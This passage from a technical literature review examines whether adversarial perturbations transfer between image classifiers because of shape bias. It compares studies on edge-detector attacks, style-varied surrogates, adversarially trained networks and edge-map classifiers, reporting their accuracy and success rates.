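The reverse experiment counts against a shared weakness at edges. Cosgrove and Yuille computed MI-FGSM perturbations on a ResNet-18 classifier for the BSDS500 test photographs and found no change in HED's score. If ordinary perturbations transferred between classifiers because they disturbed shared edge features, they should disturb an edge detector at least a little. However, the classifier attacks in this paper hardly transferred to other classifiers either, so the same fault may explain both results. The direct attacks on HED also showed that the score is fairly insensitive.

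*Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026), however, applied perturbations from deep networks to classifiers built on histograms of local edge directions, and concluded that such hand-designed features offer no defence. Perturbations computed on a classifier can apparently disturb edge information, at least when it is encoded in these histograms.

### The test of shape bias

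Cosgrove and Yuille compared two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet alone and one trained on both ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet. They call the second network shape-biased but did not measure its shape bias, which is probably higher than the first network's. If edge-detector attacks transfer because networks rely on shape, they should fool the second network more often.

The two networks start from slightly different accuracies, so the fairest measure is the share of its original accuracy that each loses. Under edge creation, for example, the ordinary network loses (75.6 − 35.0) / 75.6, or 53.7%, of its original accuracy.

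| Attack on HED | ImageNet only: accuracy (%) | ImageNet only: share lost (%) | Jointly trained: accuracy (%) | Jointly trained: share lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | | 74.1 | |
| Untargeted | 46.2 | 38.9 | 41.0 | 44.7 |
| Suppression | 45.5 | 39.8 | 51.8 | 30.1 |
| Edge creation with resizing | 35.0 | 53.7 | 48.8 | 34.1 |

The prediction holds for the untargeted attack, where the jointly trained network loses about 6 points more. It fails for suppression, where that network loses 10 points less, and for edge creation, where it loses 20 points less. Edge creation is also the attack that transferred best to ordinary classifiers. The network with more shape bias seems to depend less on whatever made that attack so effective.

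Cosgrove and Yuille suggest that the untargeted attack disturbs shape, while suppression and edge creation mostly obscure texture. This would explain the pattern, but they infer it from the same three comparisons and don't separately measure what each attack disturbs.

Their suggestion is plausible for edge creation on other grounds. The attack acts most strongly where HED detects no edges, so it tends to fill plain regions with false ones, which a classifier may respond to as texture. The filters that Warnecke and Rieck trained on ResNet-50 worked similarly when they turned photographs into "window screens". The suggestion fits edge suppression less well, because suppression acts most strongly on detected edges. Some of those edges belong to textures, especially in the first map, but many must be contours.

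The untargeted attack is the best evidence here for the shape explanation. Cosgrove and Yuille thickened the edges in the true map by three pixels before running it. At the start, HED and the thickened map disagree mainly in the rim around each edge, where this attack pushes hardest. The attack did harm the jointly trained network more, and if they also thickened the edges on ImageNet, it was closely tied to the lines that HED detects. Inversion uses the same map and transfers much better, so its effect on the jointly trained network would be informative, but they don't report it.

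General robustness could explain part of the result. Geirhos and colleagues found that joint training makes a network more robust to noise and blur, and a perturbation of 16 levels adds noise whatever its purpose. Cosgrove and Yuille did not try ordinary attacks or shuffled perturbations on the jointly trained network, so we can't tell how much of its advantage is specific to edge attacks. But greater robustness to noise wouldn't explain why the network did worse under the untargeted attack.

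Sampling error is small, about 0.2 points, because ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images. The bigger problem is that the test used only one network of each kind, and two networks trained the same way can respond differently to an attack. Edge creation also included random resizing, which the other two attacks did not, so the attacks compared in the table differ in more than their goals. The test is moderate evidence against the simple prediction that more shape bias means more transfer, and weak evidence about what the attacks exploit instead.

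### The published version and later work

All the results tables in the 2020 conference version repeat the numbers from the 2019 preprint by Cosgrove and Yuille. The two versions differ mainly in how they present the test of shape bias. In the preprint, the test is meant to find out why edge attacks transfer. In the conference version, it is meant to find out whether stylized training works as a defence, and the conclusion is that such training does not protect against every edge attack. The claim that suppression and edge creation obscure texture is also more tentative in the conference version. Both versions leave open why the attacks transfer.

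A search found no replication of these experiments. The closest is a small test in *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), on 500 photographs from a subset of ImageNet. The paper trained one classifier on HED's edge maps and another on Canny's. It then attacked HED and the first classifier together at ε = 8, aiming for a wrong label rather than a wrong edge map. The first classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 5.2% under FGSM and to 0.3% under five steps of PGD. On the same perturbed photographs, the accuracy of the classifier trained on Canny's maps fell from 76.7% to 54.2% and 54.8%, respectively. The attack therefore carried over only partly from one edge detector to the other, even though both classifiers depended entirely on edges.

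## Does changing a network's shape bias change how attacks transfer?

Some changes that make a network rely more on shape also make it a better surrogate, which fits the shape explanation. But the same changes affect the network's robustness, accuracy and gradients, so shape bias may not be the cause of the better transfer. In the closest thing to a controlled comparison, perturbations from a ResNet-50 with a very high shape bias transferred no better than those from an ordinary ResNet-50.

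The shape bias of either the surrogate or the target network could affect how an attack transfers. If the surrogate relies on shape, a perturbation computed from its gradient should disturb shape, and so should transfer to other networks that rely on shape. A target with more shape bias should be more vulnerable to such a perturbation.

### Varying the surrogate's style

Different networks may learn broadly similar shape cues but different texture cues. An attack would then transfer better if it could not exploit texture cues specific to the surrogate. *StyLess* (Liang and Xiao, 2023) bases an attack on this idea. It uses "style" for an image's colours, textures and lighting, and "content" for what remains when the style changes.

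Their method inserts an extra layer near the start of the surrogate. Each filter in a convolutional network produces a map of its responses across the image, called a channel, and the new layer gives every channel a different mean and spread:

new value = σ · (old value − m) / s + μ

Here m and s are the channel's own mean and spread, and μ and σ are their replacements. To get the replacements, the attack blends the channel's statistics with those of another random image, giving the other image at least 80% of the weight, and multiplies the result by random factors between 0 and 2. If the altered network misclassifies the original photograph, the attack draws new values. At each step, it sums the gradients of the unaltered surrogate and ten altered versions.

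The table gives the percentage of 1,000 images on which each target was fooled, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε = 16.

| Target | I-FGSM | I-FGSM with StyLess | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with StyLess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 72.8 | 88.8 | 82.9 | 94.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 83.0 | 97.8 | 87.5 | 98.7 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 77.1 | 91.9 | 83.8 | 93.2 |
| Inception-v3 | 46.2 | 68.3 | 59.2 | 78.9 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 21.6 | 34.6 | 31.5 | 47.1 |

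These gains don't come from weak baselines, since I-FGSM fooled Inception-v3 more often here than in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, where it succeeded on 17.7% of images. The difference is probably due to the use of 50 steps of 8 levels each, where the benchmark used ten steps of 1.6. The gains also hold at smaller perturbation budgets. With ε = 4 and three surrogates used together, StyLess raised the success of a strong combined attack on Inception-v3 from 67.5% to 83.2%.

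It is less clear that the gains come from avoiding style. The attack with StyLess computes eleven gradients for each one the baseline computes, and averaging over varied copies of a surrogate tends to help regardless of what is varied. The extra layer also leaves the pattern within each channel intact, so a zebra's stripes keep their direction and spacing, and only the strength of the filters' responses to them changes. When Liang and Xiao varied the means and spreads separately on ResNet-50, varying the means hardly helped, while varying the spreads added about 5 points. Random changes in how strongly each filter counts may therefore be enough to explain the result.

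Liang and Xiao also compared losses during an ordinary attack. The unaltered surrogate's loss rose much faster than the losses of the altered versions, which they interpret as a growing reliance on the surrogate's style. But an attack would probably raise the loss of the network it uses faster than that of an altered copy, even if the alteration had nothing to do with style.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Arbitrary Style Transfer*, alter the image instead of the surrogate. At each step, their Style Transfer Method makes 20 copies of the current attacked image, each in a random style. It blends each copy equally with the original photograph, adds noise of up to 32 levels, and averages the surrogate's gradients over the copies. The method adds the finished perturbation to the original photograph, so the target never receives the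 restyled copies.

Like the Style Transfer Method, the S²IM attack uses 20 altered copies of each image, but it multiplies the strength of each spatial frequency by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ε = 16, the Style Transfer Method fooled six other networks on an average of 74.3% of images, and S²IM fooled them on 66.9%. (The published averages, 77.98% and 71.55%, include success on the surrogate itself.) With the three other surrogates, the Style Transfer Method led by between 1.7 and 5.3 percentage points. Varying style thus has a modest advantage over another strong way of varying the input that takes a similar amount of computation.

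Ge and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time. The middle column shows the average success rate on the six targets, and the last column shows how well six classifiers recognise unattacked images altered in the same way.

| Images used to compute the gradient | Average transfer (%) | Classification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original with noise | 35.9 | 91.5 |
| Repainted | 44.6 | 30.5 |
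| Repainted by a fine-tuned style network | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| Fine-tuned and blended with the original | 74.3 | 81.6 |

Fine-tuning adjusted the style network so that four classifiers would still recognise the repainted images. Two of them, Inception-v4 and ResNet-101, were also targets, but there is little sign that this gave the attack an unfair advantage. Fine-tuning raised attack success by 14.1 points on Inception-v4 and by 15.0 points on Inception-ResNet-v2, which was not among the four.

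Blending restores much of the photograph's natural texture, yet it produced the largest gain. This is hard to explain if the method works mainly by keeping the attack away from texture. Ge and colleagues argue that the surrogate's gradient is unreliable on images it misclassifies, and StyLess also worked less well when the alterations were too strong. Both methods seem to need varied alterations that leave the object recognisable. Their success is compatible with networks being more alike in how they use shape than in how they use texture, but neither study measured a surrogate's shape bias.

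### Adversarially trained surrogates

Adversarial training changes a surrogate more thoroughly. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) used four small networks as surrogates: DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer. Each had an ordinary version and one adversarially trained on perturbations of up to 2 levels. The targets were ordinary and adversarially trained versions of eight larger networks.

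The attack was MIG, a variant of MI-FGSM. It averages the gradient over copies of the image that range from nearly black to full brightness, and gives more weight to bright pixels. The table shows how many of 2,000 photographs the targets still classified correctly at ε = 16, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

| Surrogates | Ordinary targets (%) | Adversarially trained targets (%) |
|---|---|---|
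| Ordinary | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6 | 13.2 |

Adversarially trained surrogates did better against both kinds of target, by only 6 points against ordinary networks but by 35 points against adversarially trained ones. Most of the adversarially trained networks in the study classify 57% to 69% of unaltered photographs correctly, so ordinary surrogates removed a fairly small part of that accuracy.

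Awad and colleagues attribute this to more meaningful features. They mapped which pixels influence DenseNet-121's output for an ostrich photograph. The bird's head, body and legs stood out in the adversarially trained version, while its feathers and patches of background stood out in the ordinary version. A few example images are weak evidence for a general difference, and a network can respond to an ostrich's legs without using the outline of the whole bird.

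In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) measured shape bias using the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues.

| Network | Shape bias, ordinary (%) | Shape bias, adversarially trained (%) | ImageNet accuracy, ordinary (%) | ImageNet accuracy, adversarially trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26.4 | 65.3 | 56.5 | 39.8 |
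| GoogLeNet | 25.1 | 65.6 | 69.8 | 43.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2 | 70.4 | 76.1 | 57.9 |

Chen and colleagues supported this using photographs that both the ordinary and the adversarially trained version of a network had classified correctly. After they cut the photographs into tiles and shuffled the tiles, the ordinary ResNet-50 still recognised 58% and the adversarially trained one 34%. When they replaced the objects with silhouettes, the ordinary network recognised 4% and the adversarially trained one 22%. A silhouette shows only an outline, so adversarial training seems to make a network rely more on global shape as well as local shape, although 22% is still low.

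Taken together, the transfer rates and shape-bias scores fit the shape explanation well. Perturbations transferred best when the surrogate and the target had both been adversarially trained, which is also when both probably rely most on shape. This is some of the best evidence for a link between shape bias and transfer, but it is indirect because the two studies used different networks and different forms of adversarial training, and neither measured both shape bias and transfer on the same networks.

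Awad and colleagues' findings may also not hold at smaller perturbation budgets. They tested transfer only at ε = 16, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was a poor surrogate at ε = 4.

Awad and colleagues also found strong transfer between ordinary networks of the same family, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201, so strong transfer does not require adversarial training. Networks with similar features are vulnerable to the same perturbations, whether or not those features represent shape.

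### What else adversarial training changes

Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool, makes its loss change more smoothly as the image changes, and raises its shape bias. Any of these could improve transfer.

A network's loss is smooth if its gradient changes little when the image does:

‖∇L(x + δ) − ∇L(x)‖ ≤ σ · ‖δ‖

Here δ is any small change to the image, and σ is the smallest number for which this holds. If σ is small, the direction that raises the loss at the first step still raises it several steps later. If σ is large, an iterated attack is more likely to overfit the surrogate, as Dong and colleagues described.

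*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) derives a lower bound on how well an attack transfers. The bound rises with the surrogate's smoothness and the similarity between its gradient and the target's. It also depends on the chance that the perturbation fools the surrogate and on the networks' ordinary error rates. Shape does not appear in the bound, although two networks might have more similar gradients because they both rely on shape. The bound also gives little indication of how far actual transfer exceeds it.

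Smoothness can also affect the perturbation itself. Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the differences between neighbouring weights within a filter in two of their three networks. Their average measure of roughness fell from 110.2 to 63.6 in AlexNet and from 36.5 to 22.8 in GoogLeNet, but rose from 18.4 to 20.0 in ResNet-50. The gradient with respect to the pixels passes back through the first layer's filters, so smoother filters there tend to produce coarser perturbations with less single-pixel noise. Coarse patterns probably survive the early layers of other networks better, whatever features those networks rely on.

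A third account is based on robust features, patterns that still predict the class after any perturbation within the budget. Ordinary networks use both robust and fragile features, and the fragile ones may differ between networks. An adversarially trained surrogate ignores most fragile features, so an attack on it has to change robust ones, which ordinary networks also use. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) applies this idea to attacks that have to produce a particular wrong label. The small birds that Zeng and colleagues saw in a perturbation from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 look like robust features.

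Robust features overlap with shape but are not identical to it. A leopard's large, high-contrast spots are a texture, and a perturbation of a few levels can't erase them. The thin outline of a grey bird against a grey sky is part of its shape, but it may be easy to disrupt. Chen and colleagues' analysis supports this distinction. The adversarially trained networks prefer shape in their answers, but most of the networks' internal units detect simple patterns such as colours and textures, and favour neither shape nor texture strongly.

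Varying the strength of adversarial training could help separate these causes. An experimenter could train surrogates with increasing perturbation budgets and measure each one's shape bias, smoothness and how well its attacks transfer. If transfer peaked at a small budget while shape bias kept rising, shape bias could not be the main cause.

### One perturbation for every photograph

The ResNet-50 networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on ordinary and stylized images allow a better comparison, because they share one architecture and none was adversarially trained. *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models* (2019) attacked them with universal perturbations, which are single patterns added unchanged to every image. The attack optimized each pattern to raise one network's loss over the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set.

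The table shows the accuracy of three of the networks without an attack and when each is attacked with the perturbation computed on that network at ε = 10.

| Training images | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Share lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 7.5 | 90 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2 | 7.7 | 87 |
| Both | 74.6 | 8.3 | 89 |

The second network has a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the first, yet both lose nearly all their accuracy under attack. The perturbations look different even when the target is the same wrong label. The paper concludes that stylized training changes which features a network is vulnerable to but does not make it less vulnerable.

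The transfer results mostly go against the shape explanation. The network trained only on stylized images appeared to resist perturbations from ordinary networks best, even though the paper's success rates include the 40% of photographs that it gets wrong without any attack. If those perturbations worked by disturbing shape, they should have harmed this network the most. They probably work through texture, which it has learned to ignore.

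Perturbations crafted on the network trained only on stylized images transferred no better to VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, which have different architectures, than those crafted on the ordinary network. If all these networks were vulnerable through a shared reliance on shape, the network that relies on shape most should have produced the most transferable perturbations. Instead, the jointly trained network's perturbation transferred best, making every network tested misclassify at least 70% of photographs.

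The paper suggests that joint training produces more general features, but robustness is another possible explanation. On the corruptions Geirhos and colleagues tested, the jointly trained network was clearly the most robust of the three, and the other two were about equal. Transfer to other architectures therefore follows robustness to corruptions more closely than it follows shape bias, though three networks are too few to establish a trend.

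Perturbations from Shape-ResNet, the version with further training on ImageNet alone, looked similar to the ordinary network's and had nearly the same success on each target. This further training apparently undid most of the changes caused by training on stylized images.

In the same paper, averaging the outputs of the three networks in the table gave an accuracy of 76.0% without an attack and 20.4% under the most harmful perturbation. That perturbation was computed on a single network but removed almost three quarters of the combination's accuracy, so the networks share many weaknesses. They don't share all of them, because the combination's remaining accuracy was more than twice that of any single network.

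A universal perturbation has to work on all photographs, so it cannot follow the outline of any particular object and must succeed by adding a misleading pattern. Networks with different shape biases might still respond differently to damaged contours. The main evidence on edge-related attacks remains Cosgrove and Yuille's test of the jointly trained network, which mostly counted against the shape explanation.

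### Shape bias and direct attacks

In general, networks with a stronger shape bias also tend to be more robust to direct attacks. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 118 networks on 106 tests of how closely they resemble human and animal vision. The tests came from the Brain-Score library and covered brain recordings, human behaviour and performance on altered images. The researchers attacked each network with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at ε = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

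Average resemblance predicted robustness poorly. The average score explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness for the brain recordings, 7% for human behaviour and 27% for altered images. But a few individual tests correlated strongly with robustness, including the share of shape answers on cue-conflict images. (Hoak and colleagues describe these tests as measuring a preference for texture over shape, but the cue-conflict scores rise with shape answers, so the more shape-biased networks were the more robust ones.)

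This correlation does not necessarily mean that shape bias protects a network. Adversarial training raises both shape bias and robustness, so any adversarially trained networks among the 118 would strengthen the correlation even if neither property affected the other. The stylized ResNet-50 is a counterexample to a simple causal link, since it had an 81% shape bias but hardly any protection against universal perturbations.

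A network's resistance to direct attacks is also weak evidence of how well it resists transferred ones. In experiments by Awad and colleagues, adversarially trained targets were good at resisting perturbations from ordinary surrogates but failed badly against those from other adversarially trained networks. Whether a target with more shape bias is more or less vulnerable to transfer may depend on how similar the target is to the surrogate.

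### Separating shape bias from stylization

The same problem arose in research on image corruptions, because training on stylized images raised shape bias and robustness to noise and blur together. In *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two by raising shape bias without stylization.

The researchers ran an edge-detecting network on each training photograph and turned its output into a black-and-white line drawing. These edge maps keep the outlines and remove nearly all texture. The researchers also repainted both the photographs and the edge maps in the style of random paintings, to combine edges, natural texture and style variation in different ways. The networks were ResNet-18s that distinguished 20 ImageNet classes. Each classified about 87% of ordinary photographs correctly, so differences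 in accuracy can't explain the results.

The table lists the number of shape and texture answers on 100 cue-conflict images and the resulting shape bias. The last column is the average accuracy over 15 kinds of corruption.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Photographs and repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
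| Photographs and edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Photographs and repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Photographs, repainted photographs and edge maps | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.6 |
| Photographs and blends of photographs with repainted edge maps | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

Adding edge maps raised shape bias from 22% to 75%, but accuracy on corrupted images fell slightly. The network trained on blends was the most robust, though it had the lowest shape bias of the five specially trained networks. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that style variation makes networks robust because it is a strong form of data augmentation, and that higher shape bias is mostly a by-product.

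One of their arguments depends on how shape bias is measured. They describe the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the one trained on repainted photographs, and it did give more shape answers (46 against 34). But it also gave more texture answers, so its shape bias is lower by the usual formula. The comparison with the network trained only on photographs avoids this problem, because the edge-map network is more shape-biased by both measures and no more robust. The counts come from 100 images in five shape categories, so small differences between networks mean little.

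The same design would work for studying transfer. If shape bias makes a network a better surrogate, perturbations from the edge-map network should transfer better than those from the network trained only on photographs. If variety in training matters more, as the success of the jointly trained ResNet-50 suggests, perturbations from the network trained on blends should transfer best.

### Changing shape bias while keeping the filters

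Even so, networks trained on different images end up with different filters. Two other techniques don't change the filters, so they would alter fewer things at once.

Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, dilate the max-pooling in a trained network. Max-pooling replaces each small window of values with the largest one. With a dilation of 2, it skips every other value, so a 3 by 3 window spans five values in each direction instead of three. The change adds no weights. The researchers then freeze the convolutional filters and retrain only the final layer. They expect the network to rely more on global shape because each later unit draws on a larger part of the image.

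The results are mixed. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, on six small datasets, ordered from most to least dependent on shape by the paper's measure.

| Dataset | Ordinary pooling (%) | Dilated pooling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5 | 53.6 |
| Silhouettes | 92.9 | 93.4 |
| Anime faces | 70.8 | 69.2 |
| Traffic signs | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| Textures | 46.6 | 42.9 |
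| Dog breeds | 71.5 | 58.7 |

Dilation clearly harms the recognition of dog breeds but barely improves the recognition of sketches and silhouettes. A network that had only become worse at fine detail would show much the same pattern. ResNeXt-50 has only one max-pooling layer, near the input, and dilating that layer widens the image patch that feeds each later unit by 4 pixels, which is a small change for capturing global shape. Sawada and colleagues did not test any attacks. They inferred the change in shape bias from these accuracies and did not use cue-conflict images, so a transfer study would have to measure shape bias first.

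Mummadi and colleagues used a more promising method. They froze the filters of the network trained only on photographs, then used stylized images to retune the scale and shift that its normalization layers apply to each channel. Shape answers rose from 63 to 130 on 400 cue-conflict images, and texture answers fell from 39 to 13 on the 100 of those images where a texture answer was possible. The ordinary network evidently already had usable shape features, but they had little influence on its answers. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues, who recovered shape from the inner layers of networks that favored texture.

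StyLess also rescales channels, so it may shift its surrogates towards shape too. But it uses random values, which could just as well have no consistent effect on shape bias.

To test transfer, an experimenter could retune one network to several levels of shape bias and use each version both as a surrogate and as a target. Each version should be paired with an unrelated network, because versions with the same filters would be vulnerable to many of the same perturbations regardless of their shape bias. Another version, retuned on noisy photographs, would show whether retuning affects transfer even when shape bias hardly changes. The experimenter would also have to check that the versions have similar accuracy and equally smooth gradients.

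An experiment to test the shape explanation itself would also need to compare perturbations on contours with perturbations on texture edges. A brief search found no published experiment that does this, though one may exist.

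## Do classifiers that see only edges resist transferred attacks?

Classifiers trained on black-and-white edge maps resist transferred perturbations fairly well, which counts against the idea that such perturbations work mainly by damaging contours. Classifiers that use histograms of local edge directions seem to resist them less well, although the only study of these classifiers lacks important controls. Both results make sense if transferred perturbations mostly disturb faint, fine-grained gradients and leave strong outlines intact.

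An edge map keeps only the edges in an image, so a classifier trained on edge maps cannot use colour or shading. If perturbations transfer because they damage edges, those computed on an ordinary network should also fool this classifier.

Random noise of the same size might harm an edge-only classifier as much as a transferred attack does, so the classifier's failure would not prove that the perturbation targets edges. If the classifier resisted the attack, that would count only against the idea that perturbations change the edges in the image. They could still have subtler effects inside a network.

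How the attacker computed the perturbation also matters. An attack adapted to the defence uses the gradient through both the edge detector and the classifier, so it measures how much edges can be damaged. A transferred attack measures how much a perturbation computed for another network damages them, and only this kind tests the shape explanation.

### How Canny edge detection works

The Canny detector first smooths the image to reduce noise. It then applies a Sobel filter, which combines each pixel's horizontal and vertical gradients, Gx and Gy, into one magnitude:

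G = √(Gx² + Gy²)

Next, it thins the lines by keeping a pixel only if its G is the largest across the edge. Finally, it applies two thresholds to G. A pixel above the upper threshold counts as an edge, one below the lower threshold does not, and one in between counts only if it connects to a pixel above the upper threshold. The output is binary, so it does not record how far G was above or below a threshold.

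Suppose every row of a small grey image has the values 60, 60, 105, 150 and 150, and the image is not smoothed. The Sobel filter gives the three rows weights of 1, 2 and 1, so the horizontal gradient at a pixel is four times the difference between its right and left neighbours. The gradient is 360 at the middle pixel and 180 on either side of it. With thresholds of 100 and 200, Canny marks the middle column as an edge, and the thinning step removes the columns next to it.

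An attack with ε = 8 can weaken this edge by raising the dark pixels and lowering the bright ones, which gives 68, 68, 105, 142 and 142. The middle gradient falls to 296 and its neighbours to 148. The middle gradient is still the largest and above 200, so the edge map does not change.

The attack can change a horizontal gradient by at most 8ε. The table gives the gradient's possible values after an attack for a strong outline, a faint edge and a nearly plain surface.

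| Place | Gradient before | After, ε = 8 | After, ε = 16 | After, ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong outline | 360 | 296 to 424 | 232 to 488 | 104 to 616 |
| Faint edge | 180 | 116 to 244 | 52 to 308 | 0 to 436 |
| Nearly plain surface | 20 | 0 to 84 | 0 to 148 | 0 to 276 |

At ε = 8, the outline always stays in the edge map and the plain surface never enters it, but the faint edge may change. At ε = 32, even the plain surface can cross the upper threshold. These are worst cases, which require the right sign at every neighbouring pixel. With random signs, a typical change at ε = 8 would be about 28, so a perturbation not aimed at edges should leave most strong outlines in the map, at least at small budgets.

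### The Shape Defense experiments

In *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Ali Borji trained classifiers on edge maps from ten image datasets. He then ran the Canny edge detector on attacked images and gave the resulting edge maps to these classifiers. He apparently computed the attacks on a classifier trained on the ordinary images, which would make this a test of transfer.

The table gives percent accuracy under 40-step PGD. It omits a dog-breed dataset, for which Borji used a Sobel filter instead of Canny, and Tiny ImageNet, where the edge classifier was only 13.6% accurate without an attack.

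| Images | No attack | ε = 8 | ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96.4 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 77.5 | 75.7 | 68.3 |
| Sketches | 48.0 | 47.1 | 12.7 |
| Dogs and cats | 81.4 | 76.0 | 56.8 |
| Icons | 88.3 | 70.6 | 68.3 |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 78.0 | 60.1 | 57.7 |
| Traffic signs | 93.8 | 50.1 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 49.0 | 25.9 | 25.3 |

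The results in the first four rows are largely consistent with the thresholds. At ε = 8, accuracy hardly changes except on dogs and cats, where it drops five points. At ε = 32 it falls further, especially steeply on sketches, probably because the larger perturbation fills the blank paper with false edges.

In the last four rows, accuracy drops sharply at ε = 8, but making the perturbation four times larger lowers it by only another 1 to 4 points. If damaged edges caused the first drop, the second should be much larger. Some of the loss at ε = 8 may have nothing to do with the attack. For example, the edge maps computed at test time may have differed slightly from those used in training. The paper gives no separate clean accuracy that would rule this out.

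On Imagenette, the attack at ε = 8 reduced the ordinary image classifier's accuracy from 96.9% to 5.2%, while the edge classifier kept 60.1%. This comparison favours the edge classifier because the attack was computed on the image classifier. Comparing the edge classifier with a second image classifier of a different design would have been fairer.

The resistance comes from the Canny edge detector rather than from the classifier's reliance on edges. When Borji let the attack change the edge map directly, bypassing Canny, the Imagenette classifier's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 6.4% at ε = 8. A network that uses only edges is easy to fool if the attacker can put faint grey values into its input. Canny removes these values by turning every pixel black or white.

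He also tried the attack on HED described earlier. It nearly destroyed the accuracy of a classifier trained on HED's edges but lowered the Canny classifier's accuracy on Imagenette only from 76.7% to about 54%. That is a loss of 29% of the Canny classifier's accuracy, which is partial transfer, although *Shape Defense* concludes that these perturbations do not transfer. With 500 photographs, sampling error is only about 2 points. However, there is no random-noise control, and the attack on an ordinary classifier, which was not aimed at edges, also lowered the Canny classifier's accuracy to about 60%. Attacking HED therefore lowered it only about 5 points more than attacking an ordinary classifier did. If perturbations that spoil one detector's edges spoiled edges in general, the difference should have been larger.

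Borji suggests that HED is easier to fool because its edge maps contain intermediate values, while Canny's are binary. In a second experiment that supports this, Borji trained a small network to imitate Canny on handwritten digits and attacked the imitation together with a classifier. The attack fooled the pair, but a classifier given real Canny maps of the same attacked digits remained highly accurate. Digits are an easy case because they are bright strokes on a plain dark background.

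### Attacks adapted to the defence

In *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness under Diverse Adversarial Settings?*, Sun, Li and colleagues attacked the Canny edge detector and the classifier as one system. Canny's thresholds have no useful gradient, because a small change in a pixel usually doesn't change their output. They therefore replaced the thresholds with smooth approximations while computing the perturbation, then tested the perturbation on the real detector.

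They compared Canny with RCF, a neural edge detector, and their own Robust Canny. Robust Canny sets all gradients below a chosen level to zero before the thinning step, so faint noise cannot affect later steps. The table gives accuracy in percent on Fashion MNIST at ε = 25.

| Edge detector | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCF | 90.2 | 50.1 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
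| Canny | 88.3 | 67.0 | 54.1 | 40.0 |
| Robust Canny | 87.0 | 79.0 | 78.5 | 76.8 |

All three classifiers depend entirely on edges, but one loses nearly all its accuracy and another loses about a tenth. An edge-based classifier's vulnerability evidently depends more on how it measures edges than on the fact that it uses them.

The adapted attack also did more damage than an ordinary perturbation. On Fashion MNIST, 40 steps of PGD aimed at Canny removed 55% of the classifier's accuracy at ε = 25. In Borji's experiments, 40 steps of PGD apparently aimed at an image classifier removed only 12%, even at the larger budget of ε = 32. The two studies used different networks and Canny settings, so the comparison is rough. But if an image classifier's gradient mostly pointed towards damaging strong edges, the gap between the two attacks should have been smaller.

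Photographs are harder to protect. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, the classifier with Robust Canny had 67.9% accuracy without an attack and 36.3% under the adapted attack. Adding edge features from a small trained network raised accuracy without an attack to 79.2% but lowered it under attack to 33.1%. With the trained features alone, accuracy was 87.1% without an attack and 0.8% under attack. The trained features were more useful for classifying photographs but easier to attack, perhaps because they preserved faint gradients that Robust Canny discards.

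On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues tested a classifier using the combined features against attacks with a budget of 4 levels. Its accuracy fell from 64.1% to 22.7%, while an ordinary network's fell from 76.4% to zero and an adversarially trained network's fell from 55.5% to 30.2%. They also tried an attack that estimates the gradient by querying the network, and report that the edge-based classifiers resisted it better than adversarially trained ones did. That attack was still computed on the network it was meant to fool, so it does not test transfer either.

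Edges helped less consistently against other threats. On images with corruptions such as noise and fog, the edge classifier was 4.6 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 points more accurate on ImageNet, but 4.8 points less accurate on Tiny ImageNet. Sun and colleagues also tested backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a small pattern in the training images and later uses it to trigger a chosen answer. Edge detection reduced the success rate of a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 from 99.5% to 9.4%, but a larger pattern still worked 55.5% of the time on Tiny ImageNet.

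*Edge-Based Learning for Improved Classification Under Adversarial Noise* (Kansana, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains from training on Canny maps of brain scans with and without tumours. The FGSM budget was 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 4 levels on a 0 to 255 scale. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the six networks.

| Network | Scans, no attack | Scans, attacked | Edge maps, no attack | Edge maps, attacked |
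|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 97 | 56 | 95 | 86 |
| ResNet-50 | 79 | 67 | 82 | 66 |
| VGG-16 | 85 | 22 | 77 | 73 |
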